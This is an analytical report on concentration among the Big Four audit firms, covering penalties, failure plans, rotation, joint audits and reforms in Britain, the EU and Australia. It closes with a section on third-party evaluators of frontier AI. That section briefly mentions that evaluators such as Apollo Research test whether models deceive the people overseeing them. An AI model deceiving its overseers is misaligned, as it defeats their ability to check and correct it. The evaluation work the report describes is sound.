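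According to the charges, KPMG's leaders approved the tax shelters even though the firm's tax experts had warned that they were close to frivolous. The firm admitted that it had deliberately hidden the shelters from the tax authorities.

Prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy but agreed to drop the charge after 31 December 2006 if the firm met certain conditions. This arrangement, called a deferred prosecution agreement, spares the firm a trial and a conviction, but prosecutors can still pursue the charge if the firm breaks its promises.

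The $456 million consisted of $100 million in civil fines for failing to register the shelters, $128 million in criminal fines to take back the fees, and $228 million in restitution. The restitution covered taxes the IRS could no longer collect because KPMG had delayed handing over documents until the legal deadline passed. KPMG also had to close two tax practices, including the one that advised wealthy individuals, stop selling ready-made tax products, and limit fees not based on hourly rates. Richard Breeden, a former SEC chairman, became its independent monitor for three years, and the IRS was to monitor its tax work for two more.

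The penalty came to about $274,000 for each of the 1,664 partners that KPMG had a year or so later. It was 3.6 times the $128 million in fees, so by the earlier formula, selling the shelters would still have been profitable if the partners had expected less than a 28% chance of being caught. The loss of the two practices and lawsuits by clients who had bought the shelters added to the cost.

Prosecutors also charged nine individuals, six of them former KPMG partners. In October the Justice Department widened the indictment, which now included KPMG's former deputy chairman, its former chief financial officer and several former heads of its tax practice. By then 19 people faced charges, 16 of them former partners.

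### Andersen's influence on the decision

Alberto Gonzales, the attorney general, explained the agreement in *Prepared Remarks of Attorney General Alberto R. Gonzales at the Press Conference* (2005). He said that convicting an organisation can harm innocent workers and "can even have an impact on the national economy". He added that the department's principles for charging organisations took account of these "collateral consequences". Thompson had not mentioned such consequences when he announced Andersen's indictment in 2002.

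Gonzales did not name Andersen, but the comparison was hard to avoid. The Supreme Court had overturned the firm's conviction only three months earlier. In Accounting Today's *KPMG settles tax shelter case*, experts judged the price reasonable because a guilty verdict would have barred KPMG from working for public companies. Caplin & Drysdale's *Deferred Prosecution Agreements* also contrasted the decision with the indictment of Andersen.

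The difference has other possible explanations. The rule that prosecutors should weigh harm to innocent employees dates from 1999, so it already applied when they indicted Andersen. They also discussed a deferred prosecution with Andersen in April 2002, but the talks failed. KPMG's offences took place in its tax practice, which it could partly close, while Andersen's concerned the destruction of audit documents. KPMG also admitted its guilt. On the day of the agreement, the SEC's chief accountant, Donald Nicolaisen, noted that KPMG said it had stopped providing the tax services in question (SEC, 2005).

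Justice Department officials declined to tell GAO whether prosecutors had considered the effects of a firm's failure in the KPMG case, or in a 2007 case against four current or former EY partners over tax shelters. Andersen's collapse very likely influenced the KPMG decision, since the officials could hardly have ignored it, but no public record shows how much weight they gave it. In 2013 EY itself avoided prosecution over tax shelters by paying $123 million.

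*Have second tier auditors impacted auditor concentration*, citing Gerakos and Syverson, reports a concern that the Justice Department declined to charge Big Four firms for fear of increasing concentration. Outsiders cannot count such cases because prosecutors do not usually announce decisions not to charge. The paper also wrongly states that an indicted auditor cannot audit companies registered with the SEC. The bar follows a conviction, and Andersen kept some public clients for months after its indictment.

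KPMG sold the shelters between 1996 and 2003, mostly when there were five or six large firms, so its conduct does not show that the moral hazard was real. The agreement could only have affected how the firms behaved afterwards.

### EY in Germany and PwC in China

Authorities can also restrict a firm's audit work without closing it. In April 2004 an SEC judge barred EY from accepting new public audit clients in the United States for six months because it had a business relationship with PeopleSoft, a software company it audited. EY kept its existing clients and remained one of the Big Four.

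Germany used a similar penalty after the failure of Wirecard, a payments company that EY had audited for about a decade. Wirecard filed for insolvency in June 2020, after admitting that €1.9 billion supposedly held in bank accounts probably did not exist. In April 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new audits of public-interest companies, which include listed companies, banks and insurers. It also fined five individual auditors between €23,000 and €300,000.

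The ban did not force any existing client to leave EY, but some had decided to do so well before the regulator acted. Commerzbank, a large bank, replaced EY with KPMG, and Deutsche Telekom moved to Deloitte. The German state was a major shareholder in both. Deutsche Bank stayed with EY. Clients had to weigh the damage to EY's reputation against the expense of changing auditors.

The ban also narrowed the choice for companies that had nothing to do with Wirecard. European Union law requires listed companies to change auditor periodically. A German company that had to replace KPMG during the ban, and wanted another Big Four firm, could choose only between Deloitte and PwC. For two years these companies had as many candidates as they would in a market with three large firms, though EY kept its staff and existing clients.

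China went further in September 2024, when it suspended PwC Zhong Tian, PwC's mainland firm, for six months, closed its Guangzhou branch and imposed fines and confiscations of 441 million yuan ($62 million). The sum was roughly 6% of the firm's annual revenue, which had been the highest of any accounting firm in China. PwC had approved the accounts of the main mainland unit of Evergrande, a property developer, which regulators found had overstated its revenue by about 564 billion yuan ($78 billion) in 2019 and 2020.

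Dozens of clients left PwC, many before the suspension began. They included Bank of China, which moved to EY, and the oil company PetroChina. State-owned companies had a particular reason to leave early, since the government that owned them was also investigating their auditor. Clients that did not need a global network had more alternatives than similar American companies would, because China has large domestic audit firms. The six-month suspension ran into March, covering most of the busy season for annual accounts, so it was difficult for listed companies to wait for it to end.

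PwC's mainland firm resumed work in 2025. Its survival suggests that a large national firm can withstand a suspension that would once have seemed fatal, at least when the suspension has a fixed end date. The backing of an international network probably helped, and the network's other national firms could keep their own clients. Andersen's indictment had no fixed end date, and it targeted the network's largest member.

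### Whether smaller penalties deter

Critics of the "too few to fail" argument reply that authorities do not need to close a firm because they can prosecute individuals, impose fines and install a monitor. These cases show that such penalties are workable, but the evidence that they deter misconduct is mixed.

Fines alone did not deter Andersen. In June 2001 it paid a $7 million penalty to the SEC over its audits of Waste Management, a rubbish collection company, and accepted a court order against further violations. Its staff began shredding Enron documents four months later. The penalty was less than seven hours' worth of the firm's annual revenue of over $9 billion.

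Prosecuting individuals should be a stronger deterrent, because a partner cannot pass a prison sentence on to colleagues. But the prosecutions of individuals at KPMG largely failed. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drops criminal case against KPMG* reported in January 2007 that the firm had met its conditions and a judge had dismissed the charge against it, while 16 former partners and two other people still faced trial. That July another judge, Lewis Kaplan, dismissed the charges against 13 of them. He found that prosecutors had violated the defendants' right to a defence by pressing KPMG to stop paying their legal fees. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2008. A jury later convicted two former KPMG employees and an outside lawyer.

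The threat of indicting KPMG had therefore undermined the cases against its people. KPMG had good reason to do whatever prosecutors wanted, because an indictment could have destroyed the firm. An authority that relies on individual penalties has to get evidence from the firm without using that threat to weaken the defendants' rights.

The monitor and the restrictions on tax work had a more direct effect. KPMG closed the practices that had sold the shelters, which made it much harder to repeat the same offence. But these measures did not prevent a different offence. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million, partly for using the PCAOB's confidential inspection lists. One repeat offender is too little evidence to judge whether monitors work in general, and the later offence involved different people and a different practice.

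A ban on new clients costs an audit firm more than a small fine because it reduces revenue in later years. It lets current clients keep their auditor, but it also protects the other firms from competition for new clients. A suspension hurts the firm more but also burdens its clients. Both penalties would be harder to use if there were only three large firms. A company that had to leave a suspended auditor would have two large firms to choose from, or one if a conflict of interest ruled out the other.

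Some of the people GAO interviewed thought prosecutors should generally pursue only the responsible partners. One former regulator objected that ruling out criminal action against a firm would give it a safe harbour to commit fraud. Most thought the decision should depend on the facts of each case. This approach preserves some deterrence because the firm cannot be sure how severe the penalty might be, but it also leaves clients unsure whether their auditor will survive.

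### What a failure plan would contain

A good plan for a firm's failure would reduce the moral hazard, because authorities would have less reason to spare a firm they could close in an orderly way. In 2008 no American agency had full responsibility for such a plan. The SEC could relax filing rules, and the PCAOB could oversee the remaining auditors. If a firm simply closed, the Justice Department's Antitrust Division had no authority to investigate the market or demand confidential information, though an official said it might offer advice.

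For early warning, a regulator would need information about large lawsuits, insurance, debts and partner departures, which audit firms, as private partnerships, do not usually publish. Partner departures may be the most useful sign, since a partner who leaves can take clients along. A published warning could set off the departures it was meant to prevent, so the regulator would probably have to keep the data confidential.

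A plan for a firm in trouble has to keep its audit teams together long enough to finish current work or move with their clients. In 2002 Andersen's teams moved largely without a plan, and most of its clients went to the Big Four. If only three large firms remained, officials might prefer to move some teams to mid-tier firms. They would need to make those moves attractive, because partners would expect higher pay and better-known colleagues at the larger firms.

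Some clients would have to hire a firm that had recently sold them services that auditors may not sell to their audit clients, so regulators might have to relax the independence rules for a short time. They would also have to extend filing deadlines, perhaps by more than the 60 days that Andersen's clients received. The plan could set the length of both in advance and give priority to companies whose lenders or investors needed audited accounts soonest.

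The US Treasury's Advisory Committee on the Auditing Profession proposed a plan of this kind in October 2008. The committee was led by Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, and Nicolaisen, who had been the SEC's chief accountant at the time of the KPMG agreement. It wanted the PCAOB to monitor threats that could destroy a large firm, and it proposed a two-stage rescue. The firm would first hand control to a small emergency management group, under rules its partners had adopted in advance, because a partnership with hundreds of owners may decide too slowly in a crisis. If that failed, the SEC could ask a court to approve a trustee, who would try to save the firm or, failing that, arrange an orderly transfer of its work.

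The second stage needed a new law, and Congress did not pass one. A trustee would also face the difficulty that no court can order clients or partners to stay, but could negotiate with prosecutors and creditors for the whole firm, which might persuade some people to wait. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which dealt with the systemic risk of failing financial institutions, made no similar provision for auditors, according to ProMarket.

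In Britain, a group of market participants advised the FRC in 2007 that companies should include the loss of their auditor in their risk planning. The group also wanted regulators to agree in advance on how to respond to problems at audit firms, so that the response would be proportionate. The FRC added the advice on losing an auditor to its guidance for audit committees. The International Organization of Securities Commissions, a body of national regulators, published its own advice on contingency planning in 2008.

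British officials returned to the problem after Carillion's failure. In 2018 the competition authority considered measures to stop a failing firm's clients from all moving to the other three. In 2021 the government proposed that a new regulator should monitor the largest audit firms' finances and be able to require action if their survival was in doubt. The law that would have granted these powers had not passed by the start of 2026.

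### Liability caps

A liability cap is meant to keep lawsuits from ruining an audit firm, whereas a failure plan deals with a firm that is already in trouble. The cap limits what an auditor must pay if investors or a client sue over an audit. GAO described caps set as a fixed sum for all audits, a multiple of the audit fee, or a share of the client's market value. A cap of ten times the fee, for example, would limit damages on a $5 million audit to $50 million, even if investors had lost billions.

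Supporters argued that liability caps would reduce the risk of losing another firm, as did a 2007 report commissioned by Senator Charles Schumer and New York's mayor, Michael Bloomberg. Insurers might also offer more cover if they knew the largest possible claim. Without a cap, some large firms avoided buying more insurance, partly because they feared that plaintiffs would then demand more.

The objections to a liability cap resemble the moral hazard argument. A cap reduces the penalty in the formula, so auditors would have less to lose from careless work. Investors would also recover less after a fraud. Some people asked GAO why auditors should receive this protection when investment banks and the companies themselves did not. A cap would not have saved Andersen, because it would not have protected the firm from criminal charges or stopped clients from leaving.

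The Treasury committee could not agree on caps for auditors' liability. Since 2008, Britain has allowed auditors and companies to agree on a limit if shareholders approve and the limit is fair and reasonable, but listed companies have rarely done so.

German law has long capped auditors' liability. When EY audited Wirecard, an auditor of a listed company owed the company at most €4 million for a careless audit, though the cap did not apply to deliberate breaches. Nobody can tell whether higher liability would have made the Wirecard audits more careful, and EY lost far more than €4 million in fees from the clients that left. The German parliament nevertheless raised the cap for listed companies to €16 million in 2021 and removed it for gross negligence.

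## What governments tried in order to loosen the market

Failure plans and liability caps are meant to keep the four large audit firms from becoming three. Other measures are meant to give companies more auditors to choose from, or to make them use the choice they already have. Britain and the European Union have forced large companies to invite rival bids and, eventually, to change auditor. France requires each large company to have two auditors, and Australia is considering whether to separate audit from consulting. The United States considered several of these ideas but adopted almost none.

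### The American decision not to act

In July 2007 GAO brought together 18 people from accounting firms, public companies, insurers, investors and universities to discuss ways of reducing concentration. The most drastic proposal was to make one or more of the Big Four spin off part of their operations, which would create new firms able to audit large companies. If the four firms were equal in size, splitting one in half would lower the HHI from 2,500 to about 2,190. Splitting all four would lower it to 1,250, a little below its level in 1988, before the mergers.

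Market participants objected that smaller firms would lose economies of scale and the depth of expertise that large audits need. Even with eight firms, a multinational might have no wider choice of suitable auditors than before if those firms had gaps in their industry knowledge or foreign networks.

Milder proposals would have helped smaller firms grow. One was a shared group of accounting and auditing experts for those firms to consult. Another was an accreditation programme for the whole profession, which would give boards a reason to trust lesser-known firms. But neither would have supplied the hundreds of extra auditors whose absence worried large companies most.

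GAO concluded in January 2008 that no immediate action was compellingly needed, because concentration did not seem to be causing significant harm and nobody agreed on how to reduce it. The first reason was weaker, since GAO's evidence on fees could have missed a modest overcharge.

The PCAOB returned to the subject in August 2011, when it asked for comments on mandatory rotation. Its main concern was independence. An auditor that expects to keep a client for decades has a reason not to upset the client's managers, and a fixed term weakens that reason. A firm that knows a rival will soon take over the audit also has more reason to do the work properly. The board asked whether it should limit any rule to the largest companies and allow terms of ten years or more.

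Most of the more than 600 written responses opposed rotation. Companies objected to the cost of teaching a new auditor their business and to losing the right to keep one they liked. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring rotation. The Senate never voted on the bill, but the PCAOB had dropped the project by early 2014.

Some later accounts, including the Australian Treasury's *Regulation of accounting, auditing and consulting firms in Australia* (2026), wrongly describe the bill as a law. Congress did pass a narrower ban in 2012, which exempts many newly listed companies from any rotation rule. The PCAOB could still propose one for other companies, but it settled for disclosure instead. Since late 2017, American audit reports have had to state the year the firm began auditing the company.

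### Tendering and rotation in Britain and the European Union

Britain's Competition Commission thought companies had a weak bargaining position, so in 2013 it chose remedies meant to make them seek competing bids. The main one, in force since January 2015, requires FTSE 350 companies to put their audit out to tender at least every ten years, though the Commission had first proposed every five. It also banned loan agreements that required the borrower to use a Big Four auditor, and it put audit committees in charge of negotiating the fee and running the tender. It rejected mandatory rotation and joint audits.

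The European Union went further. In 2011 the European Commission proposed that listed companies, banks and insurers change auditor every six years, and that the largest audit firms stop selling other services. After strong opposition, the EU adopted a milder regulation in 2014, effective June 2016. These companies must now change their audit firm after ten years. National governments may extend the limit to 20 years for companies that hold a tender, or to 24 for those that use two auditors jointly. Britain kept the 20-year limit after leaving the EU, while Germany withdrew its extension after Wirecard's failure.

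The EU regulation is also meant to help smaller firms compete. A company may not exclude bidders that earn less than 15% of the audit fees paid in its country by companies the regulation covers. Its audit committee must recommend at least two candidates to the board and give reasons for preferring one of them. But a company can meet both requirements and still choose between two Big Four firms.

A British company that appointed its auditor in 2016 had to hold a tender by 2026, which the existing auditor could win, and must rotate to another firm by 2036. The tender lets rivals show what they would charge and how they would do the work, though they may not bid if they expect the existing auditor to win. Rotation guarantees a change, but it also excludes one of the four large firms.

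The rules seem to have made large British companies change auditor more often. In 2024, 29 of the FTSE 350 changed, about 8%, compared with about 2.5% of large American companies each year between 2003 and 2007. A 20-year limit would by itself require about 5% to change each year in the long run. But all 29 stayed within the Big Four, which have continued to win the largest audits. Accountancy Vanmorgen reported that in the months before May 2026, Deloitte won the easyJet audit, KPMG won AstraZeneca's and PwC won NatWest's.

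In March 2018 Grant Thornton's British firm announced that it would stop bidding for FTSE 350 audits because tenders were expensive and it rarely won them. A tendering rule gives smaller firms more chances to bid, but it also increases the total cost of losing bids, which is harder to bear for a firm that wins one tender in twenty than for one that wins one in three.

Smaller firms have done better among the midsize companies of the FTSE 250. Eleven firms now audit them, up from six ten years ago. Across all British listed companies, BDO and PKF Littlejohn each have more clients than Deloitte or KPMG. Rotation probably helped by creating vacancies. But the Big Four were also concentrating on larger audits, and a similar shift happened in the United States after 2002 without any rotation rule, so the British rules may explain only part of the change.

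Italy is the best place to study the cost of rotation because its listed companies have had to change audit firms every nine years since the 1970s. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis, Marra and colleagues found that outgoing auditors charged about 7% more than normal in their last year. New auditors charged about 16% less than normal in their first year and worked about 17% more hours, so their price per hour was about 28% below normal. They recovered more than the discount in later years. Earnings quality was also lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

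The first-year discount may be another reason rotation does little for smaller firms. A Big Four firm can afford to underprice one large audit for a year much more easily than a mid-tier firm can. Rotation also forces smaller firms to give up existing clients, which may then move to the Big Four.

According to the Treasury, an Australian parliamentary inquiry in 2019 heard that South Korea, Brazil, Argentina, Singapore, Spain and Canada had all reversed rotation policies, most commonly because of unnecessary cost. Gerakos and Syverson's estimate of a large yearly loss from rotation fits that experience.

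### Joint audits in France

A joint audit requires a company to hire two auditors, one of which can be a smaller firm, whereas a company that holds a tender can still ignore smaller firms. France has required joint audits of listed companies since 1966, and in 1984 it extended the rule to all companies that publish consolidated accounts, which combine the accounts of a parent company and its subsidiaries.

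The two auditors must come from separate firms. They plan the audit together and divide it, often by subsidiary or by section of the accounts. Each then reviews the other's work, and both sign a single opinion. If one firm audits a manufacturer's European factories and the other its American ones, both are responsible for the opinion on the whole group.

Joint audits address the barriers that companies and smaller firms rated highest in GAO's surveys. A mid-tier firm needs only enough staff for its share of the audit. It gains experience with a large client, and the presence of a better-known firm reassures investors. A joint audit also offers some protection if one of the firms fails, because the client still has an auditor who knows its business.

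In France, a fifth firm, Mazars (now part of the Forvis Mazars network), audits several companies in the CAC 40, the index of the country's leading listed companies. The joint audit rule very probably helped it reach that position. But the rule does not require either auditor to be small, and many of the largest French companies hire two of the Big Four. That leaves them only two other Big Four firms to choose from when they want a replacement.

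The evidence on whether joint audits improve audit quality is mixed. Francis, Richard and Vanstraelen (2009), in *Assessing France's Joint Audit Requirement*, found that French companies with one Big Four auditor were less likely than companies with none to have abnormal accruals that raised their profit. Companies with two Big Four auditors were the least likely. This supports the idea that large firms do better audits, but it does not show that two auditors are better than one, since every company in the study had two.

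In *Are Joint Audits Associated with Higher Audit Fees?*, André, Broye, Pong and colleagues (2016) compared France, which requires two auditors, with countries that require only one. French companies paid more than similar companies in Britain and Italy, and their abnormal accruals were no smaller. Differences between countries are hard to control for, so the extra fees may have other causes. But joint audits probably do add some cost, because two firms have to understand the same business and check each other's work.

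Denmark also required joint audits until 2005. When it dropped the rule, some companies that kept only one auditor paid less at first. In *Leaving a Joint Audit System* (2014), Holm and Thinggaard found savings only at companies where one of the two auditors had already done most of the work. The second auditor at those companies had probably been adding cost without doing much of the audit.

The French result may be hard to copy. France introduced its joint audit rule when the international networks were much weaker there, and Mazars had decades to grow alongside its clients. A country that adopted such a rule now would need several smaller firms ready to take on parts of large audits within a few years, and experienced auditors are hard to hire.

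### Shared audits and the abandoned British bill

After Carillion's collapse in January 2018, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which had replaced the Competition Commission, reviewed the British audit market again. Tendering had brought smaller firms little work from large companies. In April 2019 the CMA recommended joint audits for most FTSE 350 companies, with at least one auditor from outside the Big Four. The largest and most complex companies would be exempt at first, as would any company that hired a smaller firm as its only auditor.

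The CMA's joint audit proposal avoided the main weakness of the French rule by barring companies from using two of the Big Four. Mazars, which had experience of joint audits in France, supported the proposal. The Big Four and many large companies argued that joint audits would raise costs without improving quality. Another problem was that a smaller firm would share responsibility for the opinion on a huge group but have far less money to pay any damages.

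In 2021 the government proposed a weaker version of the joint audit, called a managed shared audit. A Big Four firm would still sign the opinion on the whole group, while a smaller firm would audit a meaningful share of its subsidiaries. The smaller firm might audit five of a retailer's 20 subsidiaries, for example. This would cost less than a joint audit and expose the smaller firm to less risk. But the smaller firm would get less experience of the hardest work, such as combining the accounts of the whole group, and would not sign the group opinion. The government kept a cap on the Big Four's market share in reserve in case shared audits failed.

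The Conservative government shelved the legislation for the plan in November 2023, and Labour promised a draft bill after it won the 2024 election. Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Britse regering schrapt langverwachte hervorming accountancy* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reported that ministers had dropped or weakened three central proposals after lobbying, including a requirement that the Big Four share audits with smaller firms.

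McDougall, the minister responsible, ended the audit reform project on 19 January 2026. He gave three reasons in a letter to a parliamentary committee, *Letter from Minister McDougall to BTC Chair Audit Reform Legislation* (2026): the government wanted to reduce the burden on business, reform was less urgent because audit quality had improved since Carillion, and there was little parliamentary time. He called the planned reforms beneficial but said some would raise companies' costs.

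The second reason has some merit, because British inspection results did improve, but better audits by the same four firms do not give companies a wider choice of auditor.

Investors and professional bodies criticised the decision to scrap the Audit Reform Bill. Eleven industry leaders, campaigners and academics called it "a significant step backwards" in an open letter, according to City AM's *IoD boss joins criticism of Peter Kyle's U-turn on Audit reform*. City AM's *Labour scraps Audit Reform Bill to 'avoid' costs on firms* reported that FRC head Richard Moriarty had urged the government a week before the decision to pass the law in "peacetime" instead of waiting for another scandal. The professional body for accountants in England and Wales considered the gains in quality fragile unless the regulator had stronger powers, according to Solicitors Journal's *Government scraps audit reform*.

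The bill would have replaced the FRC with a new regulator. McDougall still intended to put the existing FRC on a proper legal footing, but gave no date. In February he answered a written question about an alternative to the bill by promising the same change and a simpler system of company reporting (Parallel Parliament, *Audit and Corporate Governance*, 2026). In September the government announced cuts to reporting requirements that it expected to save businesses more than £450 million a year (Ward-Brennan, *UK government slashes corporate red tape, cutting paperwork 'longer than The Hobbit'*, 2026). Nothing replaced the bill's plan to move work from the Big Four to smaller firms.

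### Separating audit from consulting within British firms

One of the CMA's proposals, an operational split between audit and consulting, went ahead without a law. The two sides of a firm stay under common ownership but have separate management, accounts and pay. The FRC published principles for the split in July 2020, and the Big Four agreed to follow them by mid-2024.

Each firm's audit practice now has its own board with independent members and its own profit and loss account. When auditors need a tax or valuation specialist from elsewhere in the firm, the audit practice pays a market price. Partners' pay is supposed to depend above all on the quality of their audits, and the profits they receive should not persistently exceed what the audit practice earns.

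Separating audit from consulting is mainly meant to reduce pressure from the consulting side. An audit partner whose income depends partly on consulting profits has a reason to please a client that might buy advice. Separate accounts also show whether a firm is selling audits below cost, which would make it harder for audit-focused rivals to compete. The FRC's inspection results improved while the firms were separating their audit practices, but other factors, including heavier fines and more investment after Carillion, could also have raised quality at the largest firms. No study has isolated the effect of separation.

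Operational separation cannot widen a large company's choice of auditor much, because the audit and consulting arms still count as one firm under the independence rules. A company that buys prohibited consulting services from Deloitte cannot hire Deloitte as its auditor, even if the two arms have different boards. The arrangement also depends on the firms' consent now that the bill has been abandoned, although the FRC can still put pressure on them through its inspections.

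A full split would remove these conflicts. The company in the example could hire the former audit half of Deloitte and keep its consultants. A company that today has only one Big Four candidate to replace its auditor, because two other firms are conflicted, would have three. The number of large audit firms would stay the same, but more of them could bid.

In 2022 EY voluntarily proposed to split itself by floating most of its consulting business on the stock market and keeping audit as a partnership. It dropped the plan in April 2023 after leaders of its American firm objected, partly over how much of the tax practice the auditors would keep. Auditors of large companies need tax specialists to check what their clients owe, so any firm that splits has to decide which side gets them.

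Three of the Big Four gave up their consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002 but later built new ones. EY sold its business to Cap Gemini, KPMG floated its own as a separate company, and PwC sold its consultants to IBM. To make such a separation permanent, a government would have to forbid audit firms from selling other services, as the European Commission proposed in 2011.

### Australia's options in 2026

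Australia reconsidered breaking up the largest firms after several scandals. In 2023 PwC's Australian firm admitted using confidential government tax plans to win clients, and in 2026 KPMG faced the allegations that led to ASIC's review of complaints. On 30 June 2026 the Treasury opened a public consultation on options ranging from disclosure rules to a break-up.

The Big Four audited 96% of Australia's 200 largest companies in 2022, according to *Australia considers tougher oversight and possible break up of 'Big Four'* (Jha, 2026). The Australian Treasury reported that these companies had used the same audit firm for an average of 13.2 years, and that one had kept the same firm for 58 years. The average for all listed companies was 7.4 years. Australia requires individual lead auditors to step down after about five years, but their replacements can come from the same firm.

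Governments could address conflicts of interest in three ways. They could bar companies from buying other services from their auditor. They could make firms separate their audit practice internally, as in Britain. Or they could allow companies to use only auditors that sell no other services to anyone, which would force the Big Four to split.

Public discussion has blurred these options. In an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, used "operational separation" for a ban on selling audits and consulting to the same client. In the options paper, the term means an internal separation with its own chief executive, board and accounts. A ban would move work to other firms, while an internal separation would let a firm keep selling both services to the same client within the existing independence rules.

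Allan Fels and Graeme Samuel, both former heads of Australia's competition regulator, have criticised the current arrangement. Samuel argued that no internal wall could work, because auditors would know that their colleagues worked for the same client. The largest firms replied that their safeguards were adequate and that auditors benefit from colleagues' knowledge of tax and other fields. The Australian Treasury noted that an audit-only firm might come to depend on a few large clients, which could weaken its independence in a different way. Audits bring in only about 20% of the Big Four's Australian revenue, so a split would create audit firms much smaller than the present firms.

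Another option would reduce the maximum number of partners in an accounting firm from 1,000, perhaps towards the 400 allowed for law firms. The idea is that partners in a smaller firm can watch one another more easily. Mid-tier firms disagreed about whether firms that size could still audit the largest companies. If partners were spread across the business in proportion to revenue, a firm with 1,000 partners would have about 200 in audit, so it could meet the cap by shedding consulting partners. The cap would then work more like a partial split between audit and consulting than a limit on audit firms. Firms could also avoid the cap by using non-equity partners, who do not own a share of the business.

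To increase competition, the Australian Treasury suggested making companies invite public bids for their audits every ten years and change audit firms after 20. It also considered letting a company keep its auditor longer if it explained why in its annual report. PKF Australia, a smaller firm, argued that rotation would let firms like it grow enough to take on large international clients. Deloitte said changing individual partners was enough. The British experience suggests that rotation could help smaller firms win midsize clients but not multinationals, and an easy exception would make the rule even less likely to change who audits the largest companies.

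The Treasury suggested that ASIC license audit firms and be able to enforce quality and ethical standards as licence conditions, so that partnerships, and not only individual auditors, would answer for decisions about staffing, pay and training. Licensing would make firms more accountable without adding competitors. It could even favour the Big Four if compliance costs fell heavily on smaller firms, which may be why BDO (2026) supported more regulation but asked the government to keep it proportionate and preserve choice.

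The consultation closed on 12 August. In July the Australian government had told ASIC to improve its regulation of audit firms but, according to The Business Times' *Australia to boost scrutiny of Big Four accounting firms*, gave no details of any new steps. The government was still considering a break-up, limits on partnership size and mandatory rotation when ASIC published its review of complaints on 25 November 2026, The Straits Times reported. ASIC commissioner Kate O'Rourke said the findings strengthened the case for licensing firms and for stronger disciplinary powers.

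### The remedies compared

Governments have mostly tried remedies that change how companies and auditors deal with each other. They have been much more reluctant to change the number of audit firms or what those firms may sell, so the last four rows of the table contain mostly predictions rather than results.

| Remedy | Where | What it targets | Main cost | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
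| Mandatory tendering | Britain since 2015 | Companies' weak bargaining position | Time and money spent on bids | More companies change auditor, but the largest stay with the Big Four |
| Mandatory rotation | Italy since the 1970s; EU and Britain since 2016 | Auditors too close to their clients | Teaching a new auditor the business; one candidate fewer | Higher fees and weaker early results in Italy; in Britain in 2024, moves only among the Big Four |
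| Joint audit | France since 1966; Denmark until 2005 | Smaller firms' lack of capacity and reputation | Two firms doing overlapping work | A fifth firm with very large clients in France; probably higher fees, no clear gain in quality |
| Operational separation | Britain, by agreement with the firms | Pressure on auditors from consulting | New boards, accounts and pay systems | Same number of firms to choose from; effect on quality unknown |
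| Managed shared audit | Britain proposed it in 2021, then dropped it | Smaller firms' lack of experience with large groups | Coordination between two firms | None, as no country adopted the British plan |
| Full split of audit and consulting | The European Commission proposed it in 2011; Australia is considering it | Conflicts that stop firms from bidding | Loss of specialists; cost of the split | Past voluntary splits did not last |
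| Break-up of audit practices | Discussed in the United States in 2007 | Too few large firms | Lost scale and expertise | Untested |
| Cap on number of partners | Australia is considering 400 as a guide | Weak oversight in very large partnerships | Restructuring; possible loss of capacity | Untested at the proposed level |

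## The comparison with frontier AI evaluators

Governments tried to reduce concentration in the audit market long after a few firms came to dominate it. The market for evaluating frontier AI models is much younger, and some people who work in it have looked to financial auditing as an example to follow or a warning. Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose systems, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Third-party evaluators are outside organisations that test these models or examine developers' safety practices. For example, they check whether a model can carry out cyberattacks or help someone make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives the people in charge of it.

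### The evaluators and who pays them

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimated that probably only a few hundred people worked full time on frontier AI assessments, at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes. Auditing one multinational can also take hundreds of people. The staff figures below are rough and date from January 2026, and some of these organisations have probably grown since.

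| Organisation | Type | Approximate size | Main subject | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | 21–50 staff | Dangerous abilities, safety practices | Donors; it says it takes no money from frontier developers |
| Apollo Research | Private evaluator | 15–20 staff | Deception by models | Probably a mix of donors and developers |
| Irregular | For-profit company | Raised $80 million in 2025 | Cyberattacks and security | Investors and clients |
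| UK AI Security Institute | Government body | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Risks to national security and the public | Taxpayers |

The American government has a similar body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with far fewer resources. Private evaluators generally depend on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) as an exception that takes no payment from developers. A concentration index based on fees, like the one GAO calculated for auditors in 2008, would give METR a share of zero, although it may be the evaluator that developers rely on most.

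Two developers have recently let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. It also named SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. On 16 November OpenAI followed with an agreement with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. METR is the only evaluator on both lists.

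### The coming legal duties

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require audits of frontier AI developers. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the act and assess their internal controls. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. It covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

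A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage is more detailed. The developer and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the fee to the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises without taking notes. A lead auditor signs the report, and the developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days.

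The safety audit of a frontier AI developer is more like the internal control audit under section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than a test of a model. The developer writes its own safety framework, which has to cover certain topics, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it. A developer could pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

California has been less demanding. Governor Gavin Newsom approved SB 813 on 9 September 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). The office of Senator McNerney, the bill's sponsor, described it as a voluntary framework, in effect from 1 January, for independent verification organisations that assess AI systems. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, according to CIO Dive. These laws give evaluators a recognised status, but SB 813 does not require developers to hire one.

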